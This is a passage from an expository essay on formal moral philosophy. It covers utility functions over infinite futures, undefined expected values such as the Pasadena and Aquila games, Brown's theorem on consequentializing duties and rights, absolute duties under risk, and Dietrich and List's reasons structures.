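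The proof works the same way as the one for rights and welfare. List all the fractions between 0 and 1 and assign a different one to each person. For any real number *c* between 0 and 1, let X(*c*) be the future in which everyone whose fraction is below *c* has a life worth 1 and everyone else has a life worth 0. Let Y(*c*) be the same future with one more person raised from 0 to 1. By Pareto, a utility function must give Y(*c*) a higher number than X(*c*), which leaves a gap between the two numbers.

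If *d* is larger than *c*, infinitely many fractions lie between them, so X(*d*) has infinitely many more good lives than X(*c*), whereas Y(*c*) has only one more. If the extra person in Y(*c*) also has a good life in X(*d*), then X(*d*) is better than Y(*c*) by Pareto. If not, we can swap that person's life in Y(*c*) with the life of someone whose fraction is between *c* and *d*. The resulting future is exactly as good as Y(*c*) by finite anonymity, and X(*d*) is better than it by Pareto. The gap for *d* therefore lies entirely above the gap for *c*, so every real number between 0 and 1 would need its own gap, and so its own fraction.

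### Weakening Pareto

A utility function is possible in some cases if we replace the full Pareto principle with weak Pareto, which applies only when every person is better off. Basu and Mitra later showed that if the levels of wellbeing are 1, 2, 3 and so on, the wellbeing of the worst-off person is a suitable function, because the lowest level rises whenever everyone gains. But this function doesn't change when only other people gain, and it fails if wellbeing can be any number between 0 and 1. For example, if person *n* rises from 0 to 1/*n*, everyone gains, but there is no positive level that everyone reaches, so the function stays at 0. Basu and Mitra proved that no other function works in that case either.

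In *A Social Welfare Function Satisfying Anonymity and Almost Weak Pareto*, Dubey and Laguzzi (2026) consider a slightly stronger principle, which applies when nobody loses and all but finitely many people gain. They show that a utility function can satisfy both this principle and finite anonymity if and only if the possible levels of wellbeing contain no subset ordered like …, −2, −1, 0, 1, 2, …, with no lowest and no highest member. Such a function exists if the levels are 1, 2, 3, …, but not if they are all the numbers between 0 and 1, because those include …, 1/4, 1/3, 1/2, 2/3, 3/4, ….

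For the levels 1, 2, 3, …, Dubey and Laguzzi give the function explicitly. It ranks a future higher if fewer people are at level 1. If those numbers are equal, it compares the numbers at level 2 in the same way, and so on, until it reaches a level with infinitely many people. Countably many landmarks separate the resulting patterns, so Debreu's method can assign them numbers.

Their function even gives the same value after every reshuffling, including the shift that contradicted the full Pareto principle. But it has a serious drawback. If infinitely many people are at level 1, the value is the same whether infinitely many others are at level 2 or level 2,000. Helping any finite number of the people at the bottom doesn't change the value either.

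### Rankings that nobody can write down

Lars-Gunnar Svensson proved in 1980 that a complete ranking exists if we keep the full Pareto principle and finite anonymity but give up on a utility function. The two principles together rank F above G if some finite reshuffling of F is better than G for someone and worse for nobody. This leaves most pairs unranked, but a theorem by Edward Szpilrajn extends any such partial ranking to a complete one. The extension is like picking an unranked pair, ranking it either way, adding whatever follows by transitivity, and repeating. Because there are uncountably many pairs, the proof uses the Axiom of Choice to complete the ranking.

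Zame showed that this reliance on the Axiom of Choice is unavoidable. When wellbeing can be any number between 0 and 1, any complete ranking that satisfies even weak Pareto and finite anonymity is non-measurable, so there is no consistent way to assign a probability that one randomly generated future is at least as good as another. The axioms that suffice for almost all of economics and classical analysis include only a weaker form of choice, and they are not enough to prove that a non-measurable set exists. With the full Axiom of Choice, one can prove that a ranking exists. But Zame also proved that nobody can define a particular ranking in the language of set theory and then prove from the standard axioms, including choice, that it meets the requirements.

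Zame had also argued, wrongly, that any such ranking must treat almost all pairs of futures as equally good. In a correction with the same title, Greinecker and Nielsen make a small change to Svensson's method and get a ranking in which one future in almost every pair is better than the other. The mistake does not affect Zame's other theorems, and we still can't spell out such a ranking in full.

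Lauwers (2009), in *Ordering infinite utility streams comes at the cost of a non-Ramsey set*, reached a similar conclusion for lives worth only 0 or 1. The members of any infinite set of generations can serve as boundaries that divide time into blocks. In one future the lives worth 1 are in the odd-numbered blocks, and in another they are in the even-numbered blocks. A complete ranking sorts all infinite sets of generations into two classes, according to whether the even-block future is better. Lauwers shows that every set in either class has an infinite subset in the other. Mathematicians call such a class non-Ramsey, and proving that one exists again requires more than the weaker form of choice. A ranking that satisfies both principles is therefore either incomplete or impossible to describe explicitly.

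One of Lauwers's constructions compares two futures by their running totals of wellbeing after each generation. If one total is ahead from some point on, that future is better. If the lead keeps changing, a free ultrafilter selects which dates count. For every set of dates, it selects either that set or the set of all other dates. Suppose the lives in one future are worth 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on, and those in the other are worth 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on. The first future's total is ahead after each odd-numbered generation and level with the second's after each even-numbered one. If the ultrafilter selects the odd dates, the first future is better, and if it selects the even dates, the two are equally good. Neither Pareto nor finite anonymity determines which answer is right, and a complete ranking has to settle infinitely many such cases.

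Anyone who wants to write down a function for infinite futures therefore has to give something up. A common choice in economics is to discount later generations. With a discount rate of 1% a year, the discounted sum is a valid utility function, but it counts one life today as much as about 23,000 equally good lives a thousand years from now. Frank Ramsey thought that such discounting arose from a weak imagination.

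Another option is to leave some pairs unranked. In 2007, Basu and Mitra proposed a utilitarian rule that does this. One future is at least as good as another if, up to some date, its total is at least as high and, after that date, no generation is worse off. The rule leaves the two alternating futures unranked. *Maximal Social Welfare Relations on Infinite Populations Satisfying Permutation Invariance* (2024) reports that Basu and Mitra defended the rule's rankings as correct even though it leaves more pairs unranked than the better-known rules based on running totals.

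A person or a machine can only ever consider futures with a finite description, which might also help. There are only countably many of these futures, even if many of them are infinite. We can therefore go through the unranked pairs in a fixed order and decide each one without the Axiom of Choice, and the resulting complete ranking has a utility function. This avoids the theorems, but many of the decisions would depend on the order of the list rather than on any moral reason, and no computer could always determine which pairs were still unranked.

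### When the average does not exist

Even if every possible future is finite and its total wellbeing is a definite number, lotteries over those futures may have no expected value. Wilkinson argues in *The unexpected value of the future* that we may actually face such lotteries. The problem affects views that count a life equally whenever it is lived, rank futures by their total wellbeing, and rank lotteries by their expected total.

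A standard example is the Pasadena game. Someone tosses a coin until it lands heads. If this happens on toss *n*, the outcome has a value of 2ⁿ/*n*, positive if *n* is odd and negative if it is even. Since the probability of this outcome is 1/2ⁿ, it contributes plus or minus 1/*n* to the average:

$$1 - \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{3} - \frac{1}{4} + \cdots$$

In this order, the terms add up to about 0.69. If we take two positive terms for each negative one, they add up to about 1.04, and other orders can give any total. There is no reason within the game to prefer one order, so it has no expected value. The basic von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, which covers lotteries with finitely many prizes, doesn't rule such games out.

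Nobody is likely to offer a Pasadena game, and Wilkinson accepts that we may be entitled to give it a probability of zero. The more serious argument uses a model of the far future. Civilisation spreads into clusters that the expansion of the universe eventually cuts off from each other, so no single disaster can destroy them all. Each cluster is at least as likely to found another as to die out, and the average life may turn out good or bad. Wilkinson simplifies the resulting distribution of total value *v* to what he calls the Aquila game, in which the probability density is

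$$p(v) = \frac{a}{b + |v|^{3/2}}$$

for positive constants *a* and *b*. Every outcome is finite, but enormous outcomes are so likely that the good ones contribute an infinite amount to the average and the bad ones an infinite negative amount. Any positive probability of this model, combined with other, better-behaved models, also makes the overall average undefined. Expected value then cannot even rank saving a child above doing nothing, although saving the child adds the same amount to every outcome.

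Wilkinson acknowledges that the model is speculative. But a defender of expected value can avoid the conclusion only by giving the model, and everything that behaves like it, a probability of exactly zero, not merely a low one.

One reply is to keep the ranking of futures but change the numbers, so that very large totals add less and less utility and very bad ones subtract less and less. Wilkinson suggests a square root, but that does not flatten the scale quite enough, because for large *v* the square root multiplied by the probability density is roughly proportional to 1/*v*, whose integral is still infinite. A cube root works for the Aquila game, and a function with an upper and a lower limit works for every lottery. Morality is still a utility function whose average we maximise, but the function is now sensitive to risk. Wilkinson raises the objection that we should settle our attitude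 to risk by thinking about simple cases, not by choosing whatever makes the averages exist.

The other replies try to stay neutral about risk. Relative Expectation Theory lines up the outcomes of two lotteries from worst to best, compares them at each point, and averages the differences. On this theory, saving the child is better because the difference is the same at every point. But the theory gives no ranking when an action changes the probability that humanity survives. Weak Expectation Theory values a lottery at the number that the average of many independent repetitions approaches. The Aquila game has no such value, because its average becomes more spread out the more often the game is repeated.

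Wilkinson's own proposal, Invariant Value Theory, cuts off equal probabilities at both ends of the distribution, averages what is left, and takes the limit of this average as the cuts shrink to zero. It gives the symmetrical Aquila game a value of 0. When applied to the differences between lotteries, the method ranks all of Wilkinson's test cases, including those that involve extinction. But it violates the independence axiom, so no von Neumann–Morgenstern utility function represents its ranking. It also implies that if the far future is more likely to be good than bad, any increase in the chance of reaching it, however slight, is better than saving any finite number of people today, a consequence Wilkinson calls surprising.

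## Turning duties and rights into values of futures

Most people think that a promise binds whoever made it, even when breaking it would do somewhat more good. A duty like this seems to concern what a person may do, rather than which futures are better. In 1993 the philosopher James Dreier suggested that the difference may be shallow, because we can build whatever matters under a theory of duties into the consequences. Philosophers call this consequentializing the theory. It aims to rank outcomes so that choosing the best one always gives the same verdicts as the original duties. Portmore (2007), in *Consequentializing moral theories*, argues that any plausible theory can be put in this form.

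### The two steps

First, an act has to count among its own outcomes. An older proposal treated a lie as an effect of the speaker's words, but Baumann objects in *Going Algorithmic* that this comes close to redefining "consequence". In Dreier's simpler version, when someone lies, it becomes true that she has lied, and this fact is part of the outcome even though it is not an effect of the lie. He compares this to practising a badminton serve, which a player may value both for the resulting fitness and in itself, as part of a good life. Possible futures already include the acts in them, so a function of histories needs no change to accommodate this.

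Accounting for who performs each act is harder. In Baumann's example, P has made one promise, and R can keep two promises of his own only if she breaks hers. Suppose every broken promise lowers a future's utility by 1. The future in which P keeps her promise gets −2, because R breaks two, and the future in which she breaks it gets −1. If P maximises this function, she will break her promise, but under many theories of duty she must keep it whatever happens to R's.

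Giving P's promise more weight creates the same problem for R. If breaking it counts as a loss of 3 instead of 1, P should keep it. But suppose R could enable P to keep her promise by breaking his two. That would be a loss of only 2, so R should break them, although his promises bind him just as hers binds her. For both to be required to keep their promises, P's would have to outweigh R's two and R's two would have to outweigh P's, which is impossible.

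Consequentializers therefore give each person a separate function. For a person *x*, it might be

$$u_x(F) = -100\,b_x(F) - b_{\text{others}}(F)$$

where $b_x(F)$ is the number of promises that *x* breaks in future *F*, and $b_{\text{others}}(F)$ is the number that everyone else breaks. For P, the future in which she keeps her promise is worth −2 and the other −100. For R, the same two futures are worth −200 and −1, so his ranking is the reverse of hers. A theory that gives people different aims in this way is agent-relative. A higher value of $u_P$ does not mean that a future is good for P, who may gain nothing by keeping her word. It means that the future is better from her standpoint, as the person who made the promise.

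The weight of 100 implies that P should break her promise if doing so would prevent other people from breaking more than 100 of theirs. An absolute duty instead needs a lexicographic ranking, in which P's own promises come first and other people's only break ties.

### One function or a new one each day

Suppose P can avoid breaking two promises tomorrow only by breaking one today. Her function gives −200 if she keeps today's promise and −100 if she breaks it, so according to the function she should break it. Many theories of duty forbid this too. Tarsney's *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists* treats it as central to such theories that a person may not lie now, even if she would otherwise certainly tell five equally serious lies later. To match these theories, the function must also depend on when P chooses. On Monday it gives the weight of 100 to promises that P breaks on Monday, and on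 Tuesday it gives that weight to promises she breaks on Tuesday instead.

The researcher Carl Shulman objected to this in the discussion of *(Almost) every moral theory can be represented by a utility function*, a post on the forum LessWrong. He accepted that a utility function could represent a rigid prohibition on lying at a single moment. The function gives infinite disutility to any act he now believes is too likely to be a lie, and it ranks the remaining acts by their effects on welfare. But a moment later he needs a new function that gives infinite disutility to lying at that moment. A Kantian would therefore have a long series of functions instead of a single stable function over histories, and describing them all as "avoid lying now" hides their differences.

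Another commenter asked why the old weight has to disappear, arguing that if she did not lie on Monday, a penalty for Monday's lies makes no difference to what she should do on Tuesday. Shulman agreed, as long as nothing she does on Tuesday can affect Monday. He replied that the greater problem is having Tuesday's weight in place on Monday, because that could justify a lie on Monday to prevent one on Tuesday. The commenter then proposed a function that assigns minus infinity to every history in which the person ever lies. Under this function, someone who can always avoid lying would never lie.

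The proposal depends on the word "always". In Tarsney's example, the person will lie at some point whatever she does now, so both histories get minus infinity. The function therefore ranks them equally, although her duty forbids lying now. After a single lie, it would also rank all her later options equally.

A fixed function with declining weights does better. One such function subtracts 1/3ⁿ from the value of a history for a lie at a person's *n*th choice. A lie at the first choice subtracts 1/3, while lying at every later choice subtracts only 1/9 + 1/27 + …, or 1/6 in total. The same holds at each later choice, so lying now is always worse than any number of future lies. If she knows what her acts will lead to, this function gives the Kantian verdict every time. But it also makes her first lie worse than all her later lies together, even looking back from the end of her life, and hardly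 anyone believes that. Shulman's objection therefore holds for functions that count a person's equally serious lies equally, but not for every function of histories.

### Brown's theorem

It is also possible to say exactly which moral theories fit a single ranking. Brown (2011), in *Consequentialize This*, describes a choice by naming a person and a finite set of futures, one of which she will bring about. He sets uncertainty aside, so everyone's options lead to definite futures. A moral theory then amounts to a list of the permissible futures in each choice. It maximises a ranking if the permissible futures are always exactly those that are at least as good as every alternative. Brown proves that a theory maximises exactly one complete ranking if and only if it meets three conditions:

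- *Agent neutrality*: if two people face the same set of futures, the same ones are permissible for both.
- *No moral dilemmas*: in every choice, at least one future is permissible.
- *Dominance*: if *x* is permissible and *y* is wrong in one choice, then *y* is wrong in every choice where *x* is available.

Any theory that maximises a complete ranking meets these conditions. To show the converse, Brown builds the ranking from choices between two futures, counting *y* as at least as good as *x* if *y* is permissible when *x* is the only alternative. This ranking is complete because there are no dilemmas.

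To see that the ranking is transitive, suppose that *y* is at least as good as *x*, and *z* at least as good as *y*, but *z* is not at least as good as *x*. Then *z* is wrong when *x* is the only alternative, so by dominance *z* is also wrong when all three are available. If *y* were permissible in that larger choice, dominance would make *z* wrong in a choice between *y* and *z*, but *z* is permissible there. So *y* is wrong too, and by the same reasoning so is *x*. That leaves no permissible future, which is a dilemma. Agent neutrality makes the ranking the same for everyone.

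The promise example violates agent neutrality, since P must choose one future and R would have to choose the other. Rights also violate it if, as the philosopher Robert Nozick held, they limit what each person may do. On his view, you may not kill one innocent person even to stop somebody else from killing two.

Brown lets anyone choose among any futures, including ones that only someone else could bring about, and he concedes that limiting the theorem to realistic choices might weaken it. For example, a single function with declining weights could count each broken promise, whoever breaks it, for more than all later ones together. Under that function, P would keep her promise and R would keep his, provided that the promises each could save by breaking their own came later.

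A theory with absolute rights breaks the second condition if the rights can conflict. In *The Asymmetry Argument*, Peterson (2008) describes someone who cannot avoid violating either her brother's rights or her sister's. He suggests that the ranking could leave the two futures uncompared. Neither is then at least as good as the other, so neither is permissible. Brown replies that an option is one of the best if no other option is better, and that no consequentialist can forbid one of the best options. If you promise to show a visitor one of the most impressive sights in Britain and take her to Salisbury Cathedral, she can complain only if some other sight is more impressive, not merely because the cathedral is not at least as impressive as Stonehenge. On this view, an incomplete ranking permits both violations, whereas a dilemma would forbid both.

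Satisficing theories violate dominance. Brown considers one in which a future is permissible if its total wellbeing is at least 0.8 times that of every alternative. In one choice, the totals are 100, 80 and 120, so a future needs at least 96 to be permissible. In another, they are 100, 80 and 60, so it needs at least 80.

| Future | Total wellbeing | First choice | Second choice |
|---|---|---|---|
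| W1 | 100 | Permissible | Permissible |
| W2 | 80 | Wrong | Permissible |
| W3 | 120 | Permissible | Not available |
| W4 | 60 | Not available | Wrong |

For anyone who maximises utility, the first choice requires W1 to have a higher utility than W2, while the second requires W1 and W2 to have the same utility, and no function can meet both requirements. The theory does use a utility function, total wellbeing, but combines it with a choice rule other than maximising. So the theorem limits what maximising can express, and someone who allows other rules can still state this theory with numbers.

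### One ranking or one for each person

An obvious way to save agent-relative theories is to rank pairs of a future and a person. The ranking would then list "the future where P keeps her promise, for P" and "the same future, for R" separately. Brown compares this to a race, where both runners want the same thing, to win, but what counts as winning is different for each.

Too many rankings now fit the moral verdicts. Two futures and two people make four pairs of a future and a person. The verdicts settle the order of P's two pairs and the order of R's two pairs, but not how P's pairs compare with R's, because nobody ever chooses between a future for P and a future for R. We can put both of P's pairs above R's, below them, or mix them, which gives six possible rankings without ties and thirteen if ties are allowed. All of them give the same verdicts. Brown therefore concludes that agent-relative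 theories, though coherent, have a different good for each person to maximise and no single "good" that everyone should maximise.

How much agent neutrality matters depends on what the function is for. Brown's proof uses it only to give everyone the same ranking, so a theory that meets the other two conditions still gives each person exactly one complete ranking. That may be enough for someone who only wants to know what she should do herself, but not for anyone who wants one function to rank the possible futures of the world.

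Some theories that fail Brown's test still compare options two at a time. In the satisficing theory, a future is permissible exactly when it is good enough compared with each alternative individually. But this relation is not transitive, because W2 is good enough compared with W1, and W1 is good enough compared with W3, but W2 is not good enough compared with W3.

*An Investigation into the Formal Representation of Normative Moral Theories* (2026), a doctoral thesis from the University of Bristol, looks for a representation that also covers dilemmas, agent-relative theories and theories whose verdicts depend on the available options. In choice theory, a rule is binary if its verdicts on pairs of options determine its verdicts on larger sets. According to the thesis, if a theory's permissions are binary and coherent, a coherent binary relation between options can represent them. The thesis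 gives a similar result for supererogation (doing more than duty requires), using relations between permissible options.

Theories whose permissions are not binary remain a task for future research. One theory that Brown discusses, Ted Sider's self-other utilitarianism, appears to be an example. It lets people sacrifice their own interests, by making an option permissible if it has either the highest total wellbeing or the highest total for everyone except the agent. Suppose an agent has three options:

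| Option | Agent | Other person | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Y | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| Z | 0 | 4 | 4 |

X is permissible if Y is the only alternative, because the other person gets more under X, and also if Z is the only alternative, because X has the higher total. But when all three are available, X is wrong, since Y has the highest total and Z is best for the other person. Comparing the options only in pairs would not show that X is wrong in this case.

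### Peterson's numbers

Both Brown's rankings and the thesis's general relations leave out how far apart the options are. Peterson thinks consequentializers need cardinal numbers, because without them nobody can calculate expected utility, compare the average results of following different rules, or add up the value of a series of decisions.

Cardinal utilities usually come from the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, but Peterson argues that many opponents of consequentialism have good reason to reject two of its axioms. Those who believe in moral dilemmas reject completeness, and those who think that violating a right is infinitely worse than respecting it reject continuity, which the rights-first ranking of lotteries violates.

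Peterson gets his numbers from doubt instead. Even someone who is sure of her moral theory may be unsure which real act it favours, for example because she cannot remember whether she made a promise. She can therefore assign each act a probability of being the one with the highest moral status among her options. Peterson then uses an axiom that the psychologist Duncan Luce proposed in 1959 for ordinary choices. Suppose a diner is equally likely to want red or white wine, and equally likely to want either bottle of each colour. Her chance of choosing a particular bottle should be 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4, whether she picks the colour first or chooses among all four bottles at once. Luce proved that if probabilities behave like this, there is a positive function *u* such that

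$$p(f \text{ is best in } A) = \frac{u(f)}{\sum_{g \in A} u(g)}$$

The function is unique except for its unit. If a borrower is 99% sure that she ought to return a library book today rather than keep it, returning it has 99 times the utility of keeping it.

These numbers are cardinal, but they measure confidence rather than moral importance. Someone who is 99% sure that she must return the book, and 99% sure that she must not shoot a burglar, gets a ratio of 99 in both cases. If she then finds a note confirming her promise to the librarian and becomes 99.9% sure, the ratio for the book rises to 999, although the promise matters no more than before.

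Luce's axiom can also fail. Suppose the borrower thinks it equally likely that she should return the book or lend it to a friend. The library has two desks, and one suits the librarian slightly better, but the borrower does not know which. With both desks open, each desk has a 1/4 chance of being the best option and lending has a 1/2 chance. The axiom implies that if one desk closes, lending must be twice as likely to be right as using the other desk. But the closure is not evidence about whether she should return the book, so lending and returning should still be equally likely to be right.

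Dilemmas are also lost when a moral theory is turned into a utility function. Peterson says that a person in a dilemma still has to choose, and that each option has some probability of having a higher status than the other. That may be true, but the original theory also implied that both options were wrong, and the function does not. His later version of the argument, from 2010, uses hyperreal numbers, which allow for infinite differences.

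Peterson uses his result to support what he calls the asymmetry argument. According to this argument, consequentialism seems preferable because it can account for rights, duties and virtues, while theories based on these cannot account for the fundamental importance of consequences. Peterson says these theories cannot do so because in many versions of consequentialism enough good can outweigh any harm, whereas under standard theories of duty murdering a friend is always wrong.

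But consequentializers also use non-standard versions of consequentialism, and their opponents can likewise use non-standard versions of their own theories. Readers of the LessWrong post pointed out that "always choose the action which maximises utility" is itself a rule of duty. Baumann describes subtler methods. One is to posit several duties, such as keeping promises and preventing harm, and let one outweigh another exactly when the consequentialist theory requires it.

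The asymmetry is therefore doubtful. Peterson thinks the result makes theories of duty more precise. For example, it raises the question of whether people should maximise the number of duties they actually fulfil or the number they can expect to fulfil given what they know. He does not claim that the result shows what anyone should do.

### Absolute duties and small risks

Risk is a problem for absolute duties whether or not anyone turns them into utilities. In *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, Huemer (2010) considers the rule that one must never knowingly punish an innocent person. If any chance of innocence makes punishment wrong, courts can never punish anyone, but if punishment is wrong only when innocence is certain, the rule almost never applies. The remaining option is a threshold, such as a 10% chance of innocence, above which punishment is wrong regardless of the benefits.

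Smith and Jackson (2006) pointed out in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* that a risk threshold can permit each of two acts but forbid doing both, because the risks add up. In their example, which Tarsney retells, two skiers on different slopes are each about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people. A marksman can save each group only by shooting the skier. His moral theory requires him to kill deliberate attackers in defence of others, but forbids him to kill anyone who endangers others by accident. Suppose the threshold is 10% and each skier has an independent 9% chance of being innocent. Shooting either one is then acceptable. But if he shoots both, the chance that at least one is innocent is 1 − 0.91², or about 17%, which is above the threshold.

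Tarsney replies that duties apply to each choice separately, so the marksman makes two choices, each with an acceptable risk. He says the same even if the marksman could hit both skiers with one bullet. But if the marksman can stop them only with a single bullet, he makes only one choice, with a 17% risk, and shooting is wrong. So whether he may fire that bullet depends on whether he could have fired two, which Tarsney admits is extremely counterintuitive.

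He has a better explanation of where a threshold could come from. Suppose you have tickets to a game but may have promised to help your friend Petunia paint her house. The possible outcomes, from worst to best, are breaking a promise, painting when you had not promised, going to the game when you had not promised, and keeping a promise. One option stochastically dominates another if it is at least as likely to reach every level of value, and more likely to reach some level. If the chance that you promised is exactly 50%, both options have a 50% chance of reaching at least the third level. Painting is more likely to reach at least the second level and more likely to reach the fourth, so it dominates. If the chance is 49%, the game has a 51% chance of reaching at least the third level and painting has only a 49% chance, so painting no longer dominates.

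This argument depends only on how the outcomes are ranked, so it works even if keeping a promise is infinitely good and breaking one infinitely bad. But the 50% threshold is too lenient for serious matters. A judge should not convict someone who has a 49% chance of being innocent. Tarsney accepts that stricter duties need further support, and presents dominance as a minimum requirement.

Averaging infinite values, by contrast, fails even in easy cases. In *How to Model Lexical Priority*, Martin Smith imagines a doctor with three drugs that all cure a fatal disease. The drugs carry a 20%, 1% and 0.000001% chance of a fatal reaction. If a death has infinite disutility, all three have an expected utility of minus infinity, so the function does not favour the safest drug. Pairs of numbers, as in the rights-first ranking, would favour it, but they would also let the slightest risk of death outweigh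 any number of headaches. Smith therefore also lets people ignore negligible risks, and he measures negligibility by how abnormal the outcome would be rather than how improbable it is.

Another approach keeps all disutilities finite but caps the total for minor harms. Hawthorne, Isaacs and Littlejohn, in *Absolutism and its Limits*, consider this more promising than infinite weights. Suppose one headache has a disutility of 1, two have 1½, three have 1¾ and so on, always below 2, while a death has a disutility of 200. No number of headaches is then as bad as a death, or even as a 1% risk of one. A smaller risk of death, such as 0.9%, can be worth taking to spare enough people a headache, because its expected disutility is only 1.8.

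This function produces a 1% threshold without the skiers' paradox. Suppose two large crowds are about to get headaches, and sparing each crowd carries a separate 0.9% risk of a death. Sparing both removes a disutility of almost 2, but the two risks together add an expected disutility of about 3.6. Sparing only one crowd is not worth the risk either, because the other crowd's headaches still have a disutility of almost 2. But this works only because the second crowd's headaches add almost no disutility to the first crowd's, and Smith objects that this places different values on different people's wellbeing. The duty also stops being absolute under risk, as it does with the bounded function for rights violations and welfare.

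### Whether to consequentialize at all

Someone who can translate a theory of duty into a utility function may still have no reason to adopt the translation. In *Consequentializing and Its Consequences*, S. Andrew Schroeder grants for the sake of argument that every plausible theory has a consequentialist equivalent, and distinguishes three reasons for using it. One, from Portmore, is that the translation is more convincing than the original because it keeps the attractive idea that bringing about the best outcome is always permissible, without the verdicts that make utilitarianism hard to accept. Another, from Dreier, is that a theory and its translation are the same theory in different notation.

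Schroeder points out that these two reasons are incompatible, since a theory cannot be more convincing than itself, and he finds neither compelling. Against Portmore, he argues that the translation can lose something just as attractive as what it gains. For example, someone may think that lying is wrong because nobody could reasonably agree to it, and the translation replaces that explanation with the lie's place in a ranking of outcomes. The translation may also require values that are hard to believe, such as that my lie today is many times worse than an equally serious lie I tell tomorrow.

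Dreier's argument assumes that calling an outcome "good" means little more than calling it "worth choosing". Schroeder answers with a theory that Nozick sketched, in which people should maximise the happiness of all living beings but may never sacrifice a human being to benefit others. Happiness comes in degrees, and one person's gain can make up for another's loss, whereas the prohibition only divides acts into permissible and wrong. So someone who holds this theory has a reason to call only the happiness "good", and to say that what is worth choosing also depends on the prohibition.

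Schuessler (2020), in *Why deontologists should reject agent-relative value and embrace agent-relative accountability*, also thinks identical verdicts are not enough. Ptolemy's astronomy gave the same positions for the stars as its sun-centred rival until the seventeenth century, but it did not explain them as well. In his view, my truthfulness is worth exactly as much as yours, but I have to answer for my own lies and not for lies of yours that I could have prevented only by lying. On this account, P and R could agree completely about the value of keeping promises, and the functions $u_P$ and $u_R$ would wrongly represent a difference in responsibility as a difference in value.

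The third reason is practical, since a common format might make moral theories easier to compare. Schroeder agrees that such a format can be useful, but argues that it also influences which questions people ask. For example, health economists often compare treatments by adding the years of healthy life that each one saves. Many of them agree that the distribution of benefits matters, and they could build fairness into the sum. They usually leave it out because the simple sum is the default and any change needs special justification.

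A single ranking can also hide moral distinctions. Schroeder considers a doctor who secretly vaccinates children against their parents' wishes. Many people would say this is wrong, even though it leads to a better outcome than respecting the parents' decision. In a consequentialized ranking, the doctor's act comes at best just below the worst permissible option, next to acts like giving slightly too little to charity. Both are correctly ranked as wrong, but the ranking no longer shows that the doctor did more good than she was allowed to do. Ranking options by goodness and listing the forbidden acts separately would preserve that information.

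## What is lost when one format fits every moral theory

A host offers a guest a large, a medium and a small piece of cake. Politeness forbids only the largest piece, so the guest may take either of the others. If someone else takes the large piece first, the medium piece is now the largest, and the guest may take only the small one. No single ranking of the three pieces fits both cases, because the medium and small pieces would have to rank equally in the first case and the small piece would have to rank higher in the second. Like the satisficing theory, this rule of manners violates Brown's dominance condition.

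In *Internal Consistency of Choice* (1993), the economist Amartya Sen argues that nobody can tell whether a set of choices is consistent without looking at something outside the choices, such as the chooser's goals, values or norms. *Set-Rationalizable Choice and Self-Stability* (2009) describes a diner who prefers apple pie to brownies, but prefers brownies once chocolate mousse is also available. That looks irrational, but the guest in Sen's example, who always takes the second-largest piece of cake, chooses in the same pattern. The guest takes the small piece over the medium one, but takes the medium piece once a large one is also available. These choices make sense to us only because we know the guest's reason for them.

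### Writing the menu into the option

An obvious repair is to describe the options more fully. "The medium piece, with a larger one on the plate" and "the medium piece, with no larger one on the plate" then count as different options, so a utility function can assign 1 to the first and 0 to the second.

Dietrich and List (2017), in *What Matters and How it Matters*, show that this repair always works if the descriptions are full enough. They replace each option with a pair made up of the option and the entire situation in which someone could choose it. For example, three pieces of cake form four menus of at least two pieces, which gives nine pairs. Since each pair occurs in only one situation, the verdict in one situation cannot conflict with the verdict in another. We can then assign 1 to every permissible pair and 0 to the rest. Maximising this function gives the right verdict whenever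 at least one option is permissible.

This construction works whether or not the verdicts are sensible. It gives a utility function just as easily to a rule that guests should take the largest piece when their number is odd and the smallest when it is even.

A possible future is a complete history, so it already includes most of this detail, such as whether a larger piece was on the plate. But one history can contain several choices and gets only one number for all of them, which is why a prohibition on lying now was hard to express. Letting the number also depend on which choice the person is facing removes this last constraint.

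A utility function cannot express some moral theories that people hold if we describe the options coarsely. With fine enough descriptions, it can express any set of verdicts, so we learn nothing about a theory by finding that it fits the format. Brown's theorem is nontrivial only because the same future can appear in more than one choice. Brown says consequentialism would be empty if it could copy every rival theory. Baumann replies in *Going Algorithmic* that this worry applies at most to consequentialism as a family, since each particular function still permits some acts and forbids others.

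As a compromise, we could allow the description to include "the largest piece on offer" but not "offered to an odd number of guests". Someone would then have to decide which features to allow, and that decision would contain much of the moral theory.

### Properties and what outweighs what

Dietrich and List make that decision an explicit part of the theory. They begin with a context *K*, a situation of choice, and the set [*K*] of options available in it. An option can have three kinds of properties. On a restaurant menu, "vegetarian" depends only on the dish, "chosen from at least two dishes" depends only on the menu, and "the most calorific dish available" depends on both.

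A moral theory then has two parts. A function *N* gives the set of properties that matter in each context. A weighing relation, written ⪰, tells us which sets of properties outweigh or at least match which others. If *N*(*x*, *K*) is the set of relevant properties that option *x* has in context *K*, the permissible options are

$$R(K) = \{x \in [K] : N(x,K) \succeq N(y,K) \text{ for every } y \in [K]\}$$

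An option is permissible if its relevant properties outweigh or match those of every available option. Dietrich and List call the two parts together a reasons structure. For the cake, the only relevant property is "the largest piece on offer", and lacking it outweighs having it. The medium piece lacks this property when all three pieces are on the plate but has it when the large piece is gone, so the reasons structure correctly permits taking it only in the first case.

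The same format covers some theories that defeated a single ranking:

| Theory | Properties that matter | What outweighs what |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | The total wellbeing an option produces | A higher total outweighs a lower one |
| Satisficing | Having at least 0.8 times the total wellbeing of every alternative | Having the property outweighs lacking it |
| Minimising rights violations | Each violation of a right | Fewer violations outweigh more |
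| Strict rights | Each violation of a right | No violations outweighs or matches everything, and no other set outweighs or matches anything |

In the satisficing theory, the weighing relation is the same in every choice, and only a future's properties change with the alternatives.

The two rights theories agree about which properties matter and differ only in how they weigh them. In Peterson's example, someone must violate either her brother's rights or her sister's. If she only has to minimise violations, both options are permissible, because each involves one violation. On the strict theory, neither is permissible, because a set of properties that includes a violation does not count as at least as good as itself. A reasons structure can therefore represent a dilemma that is lost in a utility function.

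Dietrich and List also consider a case modeled on Temkin's arguments against transitivity, in which we can cure one young person of a terminal illness, save 10,000 people from a considerable impairment, or save several billion people from a very slight one. The total gains in wellbeing are 5,000, 10,000 and 15,000 respectively. Many people would choose the second option over the first and the third over the second, but the first over the third, because it seems disrespectful to let someone die to spare others something trivial. No ranking of the three options can match all three of these choices.

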